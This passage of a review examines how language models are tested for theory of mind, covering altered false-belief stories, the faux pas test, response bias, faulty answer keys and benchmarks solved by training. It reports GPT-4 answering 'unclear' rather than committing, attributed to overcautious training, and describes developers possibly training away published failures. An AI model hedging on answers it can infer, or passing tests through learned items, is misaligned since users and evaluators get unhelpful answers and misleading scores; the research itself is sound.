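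He is right that the small products, like the standard story about Sam, don't help to decide. Someone who can multiply and someone who has only memorised the times tables would both get them right, so we need the large product to distinguish the two people.

A multiplication problem tests whether someone can multiply only if people who can multiply get it right. Many adults would fail to work out 213 × 261 in their heads because they would lose track of the digits, though with a pencil they would get 55,593. A wrong answer in mental arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that someone cannot multiply. Similarly, failing an altered story is strong evidence that a model lacks theory of mind only if readers who have it find the story easy. Ullman assumed that they would and did not test any people.

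### The same changes across forty stories

The failures might also have been unrepresentative, since they came from two stories and one model. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied the changes to all 40 of Kosinski's stories. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) One author wrote up to four altered versions of each story and another checked them. They also wrote true-belief versions of the container stories, in which the label is correct. The set had 110 examples about containers and 73 about moved objects, all multiple-choice.

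GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the original moved-object stories. This fell to 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move, and to 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-4 was never right when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 18.8% on transparent containers with a misleading label.

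A confused model would guess between the two options and score about 50%. Scores of 0% and 18.8% are well below that, so something in these stories reliably leads the model to the wrong option.

The older model davinci-002 did better than GPT-4 on several of the altered moved-object stories, scoring 66.7% for transparent containers, 71.4% for "on" and 93.8% for the other person. It may have done so without understanding more, by naming the object's real location more often, which is the right answer whenever the character knows the truth. That would also explain why it did worse than GPT-4 on the original false-belief stories.

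Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts. One of their examples supports this better than the transparent containers do, because it requires no knowledge of materials. Natalie and Michal are in a room together. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie never leaves the room, but ChatGPT said she would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring. ChatGPT correctly answered the usual version, in which Natalie does leave, and it seems to have assumed that she left in this one too.

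They also tested davinci-003 on 30 stories from ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories about moved objects. Its accuracy was 100% on questions about where the object really was and 96.6% on questions about where it had been at the start. Failing to track the object therefore cannot explain why accuracy fell to 61.6% on questions about where a character thought the object was or would look for it.

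But no single shortcut explains all the results. Most of the models did well on containers with a correct label, so they were not assuming that every character was mistaken. They could still have been repeating labels or favouring whichever contents the story had mentioned last. On a larger sample of ToMi, GPT-3.5 got 70% of all questions right but only 46% of those about false beliefs, which it should have answered best if it had expected every character to be wrong.

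### Finding the missing step

Pi and colleagues tried to find where the models' reasoning failed in the transparent-container stories. In their method, SCALPEL, they add one small piece of information to a story that a model gets wrong. If the answer improves, the model probably failed to infer that information itself. Each pair of stories differs as little as possible, sometimes by a word or two, so a change in the score has few other explanations.

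In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model then fills in what she loves eating, either ice cream or jam. In the altered version the container is transparent, so ice cream is correct. Pi and colleagues ran 14 stories of this kind 20 times each, so every percentage below is based on 280 answers. They balanced which item was in the container and which was on the label. They tested the June 2023 release of GPT-4.

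| What the story includes | What the change tests | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| A "transparent" container | Starting point | 20.36% |
| A "see-through" container | Whether the word "transparent" is the problem | 20.00% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | Whether the model misses what transparency allows | 20.36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | Whether the model fails to infer that she looks | 40.36% |
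| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | Whether the order matters | 36.07% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | Whether the model fails to infer that she knows what she sees | 89.64% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | Whether any added sentence about recognising helps as much | 27.14% |
| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | Whether any mention of her thoughts helps as much | 55.71% |

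Stating in the story that anyone could see inside the bag did not change GPT-4's score, which was 57 correct answers out of 280 with either wording. A failure to understand transparency therefore cannot fully explain its wrong answers. GPT-4 may still have misunderstood transparency, since correcting one misunderstanding may not help if another remains.

Stating that Anna looked at the container roughly doubled the score to 40.36%, which was still worse than guessing. To test whether the score rose only because the container was now the last thing mentioned, Pi and colleagues had Anna look at the container before reading instead. The score was only about four points lower.

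The large improvement came when the story added a sentence saying that Anna recognised what was inside. But this sentence was longer than the ones before it, put more text between the label and the question, and mentioned her thoughts. Pi and colleagues added two controls for these differences after seeing the result, so the controls were not preregistered.

When Anna recognised what the label said, the story was about equally long and used the same verb, but GPT-4 got only 27.14% right. So length and the word "recognises" do not explain the 89.64%. The two stories aren't perfectly matched, though, because one draws attention to the contents and the other draws it back to the label. The 27.14% was also 13 points lower than the score when Anna merely looked, which suggests that mentioning the label again made GPT-4 less accurate.

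The version with "visualises" keeps the attention on the contents and still refers to Anna's thoughts, but it scored 55.71%, 34 points below "recognises". Knowing what is inside therefore seems to matter in its own right. The comparison is awkward, though, because visualising the contents can mean imagining them, and someone who has just read "jam" might imagine jam.

Adding that Anna recognised the contents improved GPT-4's accuracy in 13 of the 14 stories, so the effect did not come from the wording of just a few. GPT-3.5 improved much less, from 22.14% to 54.28%. That is barely above guessing, so the missing statement was not the only cause of its errors.

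### How much the added sentence gives away

The sentence about recognising the contents does not name the ice cream, and the label still reads "jam". A model that only repeated labels would still answer "jam". To answer correctly, GPT-4 has to connect "what is inside" with ice cream, and then infer that Anna is delighted about the ice cream. Pi and colleagues also point out that their additions made the stories no more similar to Kosinski's originals, so GPT-4's answers probably did not improve just because its training data contained similar stories.

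But the sentence reveals what Anna knows, which a reader of the transparent-container story is supposed to work out. A model could pass by answering with the contents whenever the text mentions someone recognising them. None of the controls excludes this, because Anna is the only person involved and the contents are always the correct answer.

A story with a second person would test whether a model is only responding to the word "recognises". Suppose Ben opens an opaque container labelled "jam", recognises the ice cream inside and closes it again. Anna then comes in and reads the label, so she should expect jam. A model that answered ice cream would not be keeping track of who had recognised the contents.

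So the 89.64% result is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating the label. It also suggests that GPT-4 could use a fact the story stated about a character's knowledge, even when the label was misleading. But it isn't evidence that GPT-4 could infer that knowledge from what the character had seen.

### Is seeing part of theory of mind?

Whether this failure counts against GPT-4's theory of mind depends on what theory of mind includes. Ullman includes the connection between seeing and knowing. He bases his changes to the story on principles he thinks children already have, and he cites work showing that young children understand the difference between open and opaque containers. On this view, a model that predicts Sam will believe the bag contains chocolate while she is looking at the popcorn inside has failed at what the test is meant to measure.

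Others regard transparency as an auxiliary task demand. Shapira and colleagues concede that the transparent container requires some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably also lack. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag. It adds that many of the errors disappear when the story spells out what follows from facts like the bag's transparency. By 2025 Ullman himself had moved some way towards this view. The review by Hu and colleagues, which he co-wrote, gives transparency as an example of an auxiliary demand.

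The two sides are partly talking about different steps. A reader has to know that people can see through clear plastic, which is physics. The reader also has to realise that Anna will see the ice cream while reading the label, and that she will then know it is there. This last step can hardly be optional, since the standard false-belief story depends on it too. Sam believes the bag contains chocolate because she cannot see into it. A model that did not connect seeing with knowing would have no good reason to treat an opaque bag differently from an open one, and if it passed the standard story it would be right for the wrong reasons.

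SCALPEL's results place most of GPT-4's errors on Ullman's side of this distinction. Of the facts Pi and colleagues spelled out, only the physical one made no difference. GPT-4 did better when told what Anna looked at and what she knew. These results therefore don't fit well with the claim that GPT-4 errs because it has never seen a transparent bag.

The other view is still somewhat plausible, because people can read a label without paying attention to what is behind it. Inferring that Anna looked at the ice cream therefore takes some common sense about attention as well as about minds. Pi and colleagues count this inference as part of theory of mind too, but less so than the inference from looking to recognising. They conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but fell short of robust human theory of mind. This seems fair if "more than matching patterns" means more than repeating labels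 or copying the plots of familiar stories. The experiment did not test every pattern a model might have learned.

### How people did on the altered stories

The argument that failures outweigh successes depends on people finding the altered stories easy, but they often don't. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave 757 people recruited online one altered false-belief story each, aiming for about 50 people per story. They also collected 225 answers from each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

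| | People | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard false-belief stories | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Altered stories | Failed on half of them | Poor, as in earlier studies |

Hu and colleagues note that the models also did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. But even people fell far short of the perfect score they should get if the change were "trivial". Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or overlooked a physical fact such as transparency.

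These 757 people presumably all had a theory of mind, so failing one of these stories does not by itself show that a reader lacks it. Shapira and colleagues propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have the ability in general. By that rule, many of these participants would not have it either.

An invented example comparing a reasoner with a *script-follower* shows how much a story's difficulty matters. The script-follower always expects the usual mistake and passes an altered story only 5% of the time.

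| Story | Reasoner passes | A failure favours the script-follower by | A pass favours the reasoner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Half of people fail | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A single failure is strong evidence on the easy story, as Ullman said, but weak evidence on the hard one, where a pass would be much stronger evidence. Without human scores for a story, nobody can know which row applies to it.

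The human scores don't excuse every failure by the models. Pi and colleagues cite these scores as though they were about labelled containers, but the examples Strachan and colleagues give involve moved objects, with changes such as making the hiding places transparent or asking about the person who moved the object. The scores are therefore not a clear baseline for the ice cream stories. The natural next step would be to give people all eight versions of Anna's story. If their accuracy also jumped once the story said she recognised the contents, GPT-4's failures would look much more human. If people did well from the start, that would suggest they made an inference that GPT-4 needed the added sentence to supply.

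### When every detail seems to matter

People may fail partly because they assume that every detail in a story matters. If a story ends with Sam reading the label, many readers will expect the label to affect what she thinks and may look for a reason why it should.

Hu and colleagues found a good example in the set by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive at a company's headquarters holds only audio files but is, "confusingly", clearly labeled "video files". A newly hired engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss that the drive contains audio.

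The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused, most obviously the engineer, who is new and has never seen the drive before. A reader might well conclude that the label misled her. That answer would be marked wrong, even though the reader reached it by reasoning about a mind, the writer's rather than the engineer's.

Written details can mislead even when they are true and obvious. Hu and colleagues imagine adding to the transparent-bag story that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Anyone watching the scene would take this for granted, but in print it sounds as if the writer is ruling out every way of knowing the contents except the label, and the reader may forget that Sam can see the popcorn.

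Shapira and colleagues offer two related explanations for the models' errors. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as that Sam sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may learn to expect surprises. Developers also train newer models to be helpful and follow instructions, which might lead a model to treat every detail as important. This could be why GPT-4 did worse than older models on some of the altered stories, but the researchers did not test it. Hu and colleagues suspect that people are better at ignoring such details when they know they are being tested.

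An experimenter could check this by deleting "yet, confusingly", or by stating in advance that some details are irrelevant, and then giving both versions to people and models. If accuracy rose sharply, the original wording was causing errors that had little to do with the character's belief. But such wording cannot easily explain ChatGPT's mistake about the ring, since that story only lists actions and never suggests that anyone is confused.

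Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, object to written stories more generally, mainly because a story stands in for an experiment in which a person is present and responds to what happens. Stories often convey a difference in what two characters can see with only the word "not". They would prefer to place the model in a simulated environment, where a program can randomly vary the rooms and movements.

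As a trial, Ma and colleagues rebuilt the moved-object task in a simple grid of rooms. Green puts a ball in one room while Red watches. Red goes into another room and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball. The question is whether Red has a false belief about where the ball is. They generated 100 examples of each task and included a reality check, in which the model only had to name the closest object at the end of a series of moves. GPT-4 got 83% of the reality checks right, or 95% after seeing one worked example.

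The reality check is the kind of control that the transparent-container stories lacked at first. A model that cannot follow the moves will get some beliefs wrong for that reason, and the check gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The simulation only partly avoids the problems of text, since the models still read a written description of the rooms and moves. That description has no narrator calling anything confusing, but it is long and repetitive, which adds a different task demand.

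### What newer models' answers can show

Models released after Ullman's GPT-3.5 did not improve on all of his stories. GPT-4 did well when someone had told the character the truth, but failed every moved-object story with transparent containers. Its results also varied widely between studies. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 30 of Kosinski's 40 tasks, whose controls included transparent containers. At least ten of the tasks it solved must have been about labelled containers, because only 20 of the 40 were about moved objects. Pi and colleagues tested a GPT-4 release from the same month, and it was right about a fifth of the time on transparent containers. The studies differed in how the stories were worded and how the questions were asked, and either could explain the gap. Neither percentage should be read as a measure of GPT-4's general ability to understand what people can see.

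These releases are now more than three years old, and the leading models of 2026 may well answer all eight original stories correctly. That would be less informative now than in early 2023, because the transparent bag story has been in print since then and Hu and colleagues reproduce it in full. A newer model could have learned the answer from the papers about it. Ullman foresaw this and, in a footnote, apologised to future researchers for probably making their work harder.

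A more informative test would use new stories that change what a character can see, has heard or has done, along with versions in which the same details don't affect the character's belief. For example, the bag might be transparent but in a dark room, or Sam might be able to read but have her back to the label. Judging a model's failures would also require human scores on the same stories. Passing this test would be better evidence of theory of mind than any number of correct answers about the original bag, because a model couldn't pass by repeating the label or by always naming the contents of a transparent bag.

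## The faux pas test and how answering habits distort its scores

Jill has just moved into a new house. She goes shopping with her mother, buys some curtains and hangs them in her bedroom. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the room.

This story is from the faux pas test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in a version for children in 1999. A reader who understands it has worked out that Lisa doesn't know the curtains are new and that Jill is hurt. The tester asks four questions. The first is whether someone said something they should not have said, and the second is what they said. The third checks that the reader followed the events. The fourth is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to the fourth question is no in every story of the test.

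The story never states that Lisa didn't know, whereas the Sally-Anne story states that Sally was out of the room when Anne made the switch. The reader has to infer Lisa's ignorance from what she says, because a best friend who knew would probably have been more tactful. A very literal reader could therefore reply that the story doesn't say whether she knew.

### Two models, opposite results

Strachan and colleagues used the faux pas test as one of five in their study of 1,907 people and several language models. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments. Each model took every test 15 times, in separate chats so that nothing carried over between runs. The researchers also wrote new stories for four of the tests, in case the models had memorised the published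 ones. For the faux pas test, they added five new stories to the ten published ones.

The table shows how each model did compared with people.

| Test | What the respondent has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say where a character will look for a moved object | Same, near-perfect | Same, near-perfect | Same, near-perfect |
| Irony | Say whether a speaker means what they say | Better | Worse | Worse |
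| Hinting | Say what a speaker is indirectly asking for | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says something untrue | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Say whether the speaker knew | Worse | Much worse | Better |

LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three models on the other tests, but on the faux pas test it scored 100% in all but one of 15 runs. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every story except one. GPT-4 and LLaMA2 did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain the contrast. But the new stories had the same structure as the published ones, and the answer to the last question was still always no. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that new stories of this kind are a weak control against shortcuts.

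These scores are based only on the last question, whereas the original rules require a respondent to get all four right. Strachan and colleagues rescored the test under those rules and found the same order, with GPT-4 an estimated 27 points behind people and LLaMA2 13 points ahead.

The rescoring lowered people's scores because a sizeable minority answered no to the first question. They thought it was about whether the speaker was at fault, and explained that he had done nothing wrong because he didn't know. They understood that he didn't know but still lost the point, so the stricter scoring underestimated them.

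### What GPT-4 would not say

Both GPT models correctly reported that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that the story left this unclear. Nearly all of the GPT models' errors were noncommittal answers like this one. Only two of 349 responses said the speaker did know. People almost never gave a noncommittal answer, according to *Peer Review Information* (2024), the journal's published correspondence between reviewers and researchers.

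Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer what Lisa knew. It might consider her ignorance as one of several possibilities but be unable to choose between them, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. Or it might identify her ignorance as the most likely explanation but not commit to it, which they call hyperconservatism.

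To find out, the researchers changed the last question to ask whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 should still fail if it could not make the inference, and should describe the two possibilities as equally plausible if it could not choose between them. Instead, it answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had originally failed because it did not commit to an answer, not because it could not make the inference.

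The explanations that GPT-4 added were less impressive. The most common kind was circular, for example that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. Explanations from either GPT model rarely included the argument that the speaker would have been more careful if she had known. A circular explanation doesn't prove that the answer was a guess, since people often explain themselves badly too. No people took this version of the test, so it is hard to say how much better their explanations would have been.

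### Full marks for a fixed answer

One of the journal's reviewers raised the more basic problem that if the correct answer is always the same, a model that favours that answer will pass without understanding anything. The reviewer had asked GPT-4 the first faux pas question without a story, and it nearly always answered yes.

As the researchers replied, a habit of saying yes can't explain why GPT-4 answered "unclear" when asked whether Lisa knew. But they accepted that a habit of answering "did not know" could explain both GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question and LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the original one.

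An invented example shows how such a habit can distort a score. Three respondents read 20 faux pas stories, in which the speaker did not know, and 20 *knowledge-implied* stories, in which the speaker evidently knew. The first respondent always answers "did not know". The second works out each answer and makes a few mistakes. The third also works out each answer but is so cautious that it replies "unclear" to 12 stories of each kind.

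| Respondent | "Did not know" on faux pas stories | "Did not know" on knowledge-implied stories | Score on faux pas stories alone | Score on all 40 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 50% | 0 points |
| Attentive | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 90% | 90% | 80 points |
| Cautious | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 40 points |

Sensitivity here is how much more often a respondent answers "did not know" when the speaker really didn't know than when the speaker did. Response bias is a preference for one answer regardless of the story. The fixed-answer respondent has the highest score on the faux pas stories but no sensitivity. Adding knowledge-implied stories reveals this lack of sensitivity, much as true-belief controls reveal that a model predicts a false belief for every character.

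Even on all 40 stories, the fixed answer scores 50% and the cautious respondent only 40%, because "unclear" counts as an error. To rank these two correctly, the tester therefore has to use a balanced set of stories and also either record "unclear" separately from wrong answers or ask a question that requires a choice.

### Stories in which the speaker knew

Strachan and colleagues did both in a second follow-up. They wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy at school who spent his time alone writing poetry. He has since become confident, and at a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas ending, Amanda tells him about an awkward boy from her class who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the knowledge-implied ending, she asks whether he still writes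 poetry. The question is whether Amanda more likely knew or did not know that Michael was the boy from her class.

Each model read every version 15 times, giving 90 answers for each type of ending. A new group of 900 people read one version each. The table shows how often respondents were unsure whether the speaker knew and how often they reported that someone had said something they should not have.

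| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure: faux pas | 4% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsure: neutral | 9% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsure: knowledge implied | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported an offence: faux pas | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported an offence: neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Reported an offence: knowledge implied | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

People and both GPT models were more likely to answer "did not know" after the faux pas ending than after the neutral one, and more likely to answer "knew" when the ending implied knowledge. A fixed habit of answering "did not know" cannot produce this pattern, so GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question probably wasn't due to response bias alone.

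LLaMA2 also answered "did not know" more often after the faux pas ending than after the neutral one, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral and knowledge-implied endings. Strachan and colleagues concluded that its apparent superiority on the original test was illusory and possibly came from a bias towards attributing ignorance. This bias cannot have been completely fixed, because LLaMA2's answers shifted between the faux pas and neutral endings by about as much as people's did. Calculated from the published statistics, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no difference to 1, is roughly 0.33 for LLaMA2 and 0.30 for people.

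The experiment also did not establish that LLaMA2 ignored the evidence of knowledge. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.56, so the results were only about 1.8 times as probable if the two endings made no difference as if they did. The clearest sign of response bias is that LLaMA2 answered the other question by reporting an offence in every story, including the one in which Amanda only asks where the bar is.

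The simple rule "if the remark is rude, the speaker did not know" would explain LLaMA2's answers fairly well. A model following this rule would pass the original test, would answer differently after faux pas and neutral endings, and would treat a question about the bar the same as a friendly question about poetry. GPT-4 did distinguish those two questions, so it must have been doing something more.

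But rudeness could still have helped GPT-4 with the faux pas endings. In the stories about Michael's poetry, a portrait in a friend's living room and a colleague's bright green car, the speaker who doesn't know is rude and the speaker who knows is friendly. Two further endings would separate rudeness from ignorance, because a respondent relying on rudeness would get both wrong. In one, Amanda recognises Michael and mocks his poems to hurt him. In the other, she doesn't recognise him and fondly remembers a boy in her class who wrote beautifully.

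### Is caution a habit or a failure?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was cautious because developers train models to avoid making things up. The story doesn't include whether Lisa knew, so a model trained this way could answer that it is unclear. One reviewer took this to mean that the poor faux pas score was not truly GPT-4's failure, and that the experiments conclusively showed human-level theory of mind.

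The more critical reviewer objected that this caution should have hurt GPT-4 on the hinting test too. Someone who says "it's hot in here" doesn't state that they want the window open, yet GPT-4 explained hints better than people did. The researchers replied that the hinting test encourages respondents to speculate, whereas the faux pas test requires them to commit to a conclusion. This distinction is reasonable, and an experimenter could easily test it by asking yes-or-no questions about hints, such as whether the speaker wanted the window open. If the researchers are right, GPT-4 should be cautious on these questions too.

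GPT-4's caution in the second follow-up was well placed. It was unsure in 47% of the neutral stories, which give little evidence either way, but in only 7% of the faux pas stories. People were unsure in 9% of the neutral stories. This difference counts against GPT-4 as a match for human behaviour, but someone who wants a model's confidence to match the evidence might prefer its answers.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 had already inferred from the original question that Lisa probably didn't know. According to the hyperconservatism explanation, it had, but it refrained from saying so. But Strachan and colleagues also write in their discussion that GPT models do not make such inferences *spontaneously* to reduce uncertainty. If so, asking which answer was more likely prompted GPT-4 to make the inference as well as to commit to an answer.

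The researchers also rescored the test a second way, giving credit to any answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, even if it did not endorse it, and the scores rose only marginally. If GPT-4 had usually worked out that Lisa did not know and merely declined to commit, one might expect it to mention the possibility more often. This isn't decisive, because the same training could discourage a model from mentioning anything that the text doesn't state. Still, the claim that GPT-4 had already made the inference has less support than its perfect score on the reworded question suggests.

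When asked in the right way, GPT-4 could tell that the speaker probably didn't know. To test whether it would also use this information to predict what people do, one could ask it how Lisa will react when she learns that the curtains are new, without mentioning what she knew. If it predicted that she would be embarrassed and apologise, it would be relying on her ignorance, and answering "unclear" would look like a mere habit. If it were just as likely to predict that she would shrug, the problem would extend beyond how it answers one type of question.

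Strachan was cautious about what the results meant. He told IEEE Spectrum that researchers have no method for testing whether theory of mind exists and don't know what such a method would look like.

### Telling the model to choose

If GPT-4's problem was reluctance to commit, an instruction to commit should help. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to settle on the single most likely answer, answer briefly and take the characters' perspective. They ran a longer version of the faux pas test, originally written for adults, ten times in English and ten in German. They counted words such as "maybe" separately, so a hedged answer could still be correct.

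GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, close to the 95% that adults scored in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German. GPT-4 hedged in up to 42% of its answers, more than GPT-3.5 did, even though it scored higher. So hedging is different from failing to choose. A respondent who says that Lisa "probably" did not know has still answered the question.

The 92% is weaker support for hyperconservatism than it appears, because it covers six questions per story and only one is about what the speaker knew or remembered. The others include who made the remark, why it was awkward and how the other person felt. In English, GPT-4 lost an average of 4.4 points out of 54 over the nine stories that counted. Depending on how many of those points it lost on the nine knowledge questions, the kind it had trouble with before, it got anywhere from about half to all of them right.

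The score also came only from stories containing a faux pas, so the model may have been answering "did not know" out of habit. Holl-Etten and colleagues point out that they used different questions and a later release of GPT-4 as well as different instructions. To find out how much the instruction to commit mattered, they would have needed to run the same test without it.

Results from another benchmark suggest that instructions can have unpredictable effects. *UniToMBench* (2025) asks models faux pas questions with and without a prompting method meant to make them take a character's perspective.

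| Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.9% | 9.3% |

The method helped GPT-4o slightly and hurt the other two models. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o without the method but worse with it. A researcher who tried only one set of instructions would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was better at recognising a faux pas.

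None of these results comes from a recent model. Holl-Etten and colleagues published in January 2026 but collected their data in November 2023, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The leading models of 2026 might commit to an answer more readily or be even more cautious. Either way, their scores on the original faux pas stories would have the same problem, because a model could pass by always giving the same answer.

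### When the answer key is in doubt

So far "unclear" has counted as a mistake, but sometimes it may be a fair answer. In one faux pas story, Uncle Tom tells someone who has made him an apple pie that he doesn't like apple pie. According to the answer key, he did not know the pie was apple. A reviewer of the study by Strachan and colleagues agreed with ChatGPT, which had answered that this was unclear. Uncle Tom might have known the pie was apple and assumed that everyone remembered he didn't like it. The reviewer knew of a real case just like this, involving a banana cake.

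Only 78.40% of people gave the expected answer to the apple pie story, compared with 92.16% for Jill's curtains. The researchers replaced the apple pie story as the example in their paper. The human disagreement does not fully justify ChatGPT's response, though, because ChatGPT declined to give an answer. People hardly ever gave noncommittal answers, so most of those who missed the question presumably said that Uncle Tom *did* know.

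Another story has a question with two good answers. Alice wins a story competition while Emma, who badly wanted to win, is away from school. The next day Alice tells Emma that she is sorry about Emma's story. Emma asks what she means, and Alice says it was nothing. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma had not heard the results. She had not when she first spoke, but she evidently had by the end, which is why she backed away from the subject. Strachan and colleagues noticed that both people and models sometimes gave the second answer, and accepted it as correct. Removing the story did not change the overall pattern.

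The longer test used by Holl-Etten and colleagues also has a story about a competition. Over ten runs, GPT-4 scored exactly 50 out of 60 on it in both English and German, as it would if it missed the same question out of six every time. The published scores don't show which question it missed or whether the answer key was at fault, but such a regular loss of points is a good reason to reread the questions.

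Some answer keys contain errors. In an informal evaluation posted online, a small group gave GPT-4 questions from ToMi, the computer-generated stories about moved objects, and had it write out its reasoning. GPT-4 agreed with the key on 282 of 350 questions (80.6%). The group reviewed the 68 disagreements and judged that GPT-4 was right and the key was wrong in 27 (40%). Without those 27 questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 87.3%.

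A commenter asked whether the group had also looked for questions where GPT-4 and the key agreed on a wrong answer, and they had not. Checking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the group had corrected the 27 wrong keys instead of removing the questions, GPT-4 would have had 309 correct answers out of 350, or 88.3%. But if GPT-4 and the key were both wrong on 27 of the 282 questions where they agreed, fewer than one in ten, correcting those as well would have brought the score back down to 80.6%.

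The group's next improvement had a similar flaw. Some ToMi stories are absurd, with cupboards in crawlspaces, so the group replaced the names of characters and places with single letters. They reran only the questions that GPT-4 had missed, and its accuracy rose to 97.5%. But when they took 20 of the missed questions and asked each one ten more times, unchanged, GPT-4 got 48% of the answers right. At that rate, repeating all the missed questions would have raised its accuracy from 87.3% to about 93%, so more than half of the improvement may have come from repeating the questions rather than from using letters.

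A fairer check would take a random sample of all the questions, whether or not the model agreed with the key, and have people answer them without seeing the model's answer or the key's. This would be especially important for a model trained on ToMi, because it could have learned the key's mistakes too.

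## Benchmarks solved by training on them

Training can raise a model's score on a theory-of-mind benchmark in three ways. The test items may already be in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer may also update a released model on published failures, so that it passes those items while its underlying process stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this training away, whether the developer changes the model's parameters or only adds worked examples to the prompt. Finally, researchers may openly train a model on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. The model then learns how the questions work, even if it never sees a test item during training.

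Outsiders can rarely check whether a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, was contaminated or had its failures trained away. They cannot search its training text for the story about Sam and her popcorn. The developer can also change the model without changing its name, and may train it on the stories that researchers submit. If a model fails a story in March and passes it in June, an outsider cannot tell whether it got better at reasoning about beliefs or learned that story.

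Deliberate training is much easier to study than hidden training because the researchers choose the training items. It is also the best available guide to how hidden training could affect a score.

### From formulaic stories to ToMi

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) used templates to generate stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Every model they tried failed, and accuracy fell further when they added random sentences to the test stories. A year later, Le, Boureau and Nickel argued in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that such formulaic stories made the evaluation flawed, especially for models trained on them.

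Suppose that in every false-belief story, the fourth sentence names the object's first container and the sixth names its second. A model that trains on a few hundred of these stories can learn to answer with the container in the fourth sentence. If true-belief stories are a sentence shorter, it can also tell the two types apart by length. One extra sentence would break both rules, so a model that relied on position should lose accuracy when random sentences are added.

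Le and colleagues wrote a new generator, ToMi, that adds irrelevant sentences ("Mila loves the plum") and varies the order of events. The program tracks what each character believes as it generates each story. It discards stories until it has equal numbers of three types: true belief, false belief, and second-order false belief, in which one character is wrong about what another believes. This balance prevents a model from doing well by assuming that everyone is mistaken.

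But one program still generates every ToMi story, and a model trained on some of them can learn the patterns it produces. Soubki and Rambow (2025) note in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* that later researchers found ToMi vulnerable to similar problems.

### Using a tiny model to test the benchmark

Soubki and Rambow propose evaluating a benchmark by training a small, old model on it. If the model does unexpectedly well, the questions are either unusually easy or contain patterns that a model can exploit. Soubki and Rambow trained BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5, which have between 110 and 250 million parameters, on four benchmarks and averaged the results.

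| Benchmark | Material | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Stories written by a language model | 97–100% |
| BigToM | Stories written by a language model | 93–97% |
| FANToM | Conversations that characters join and leave | 49–66% |
| Common-ToM | Natural human conversations | 61% |

They chose SimpleToM and BigToM because large models already did very well on them. Of the 16 studies they surveyed, every one that found a model outperforming people on some measure omitted checks of this kind.

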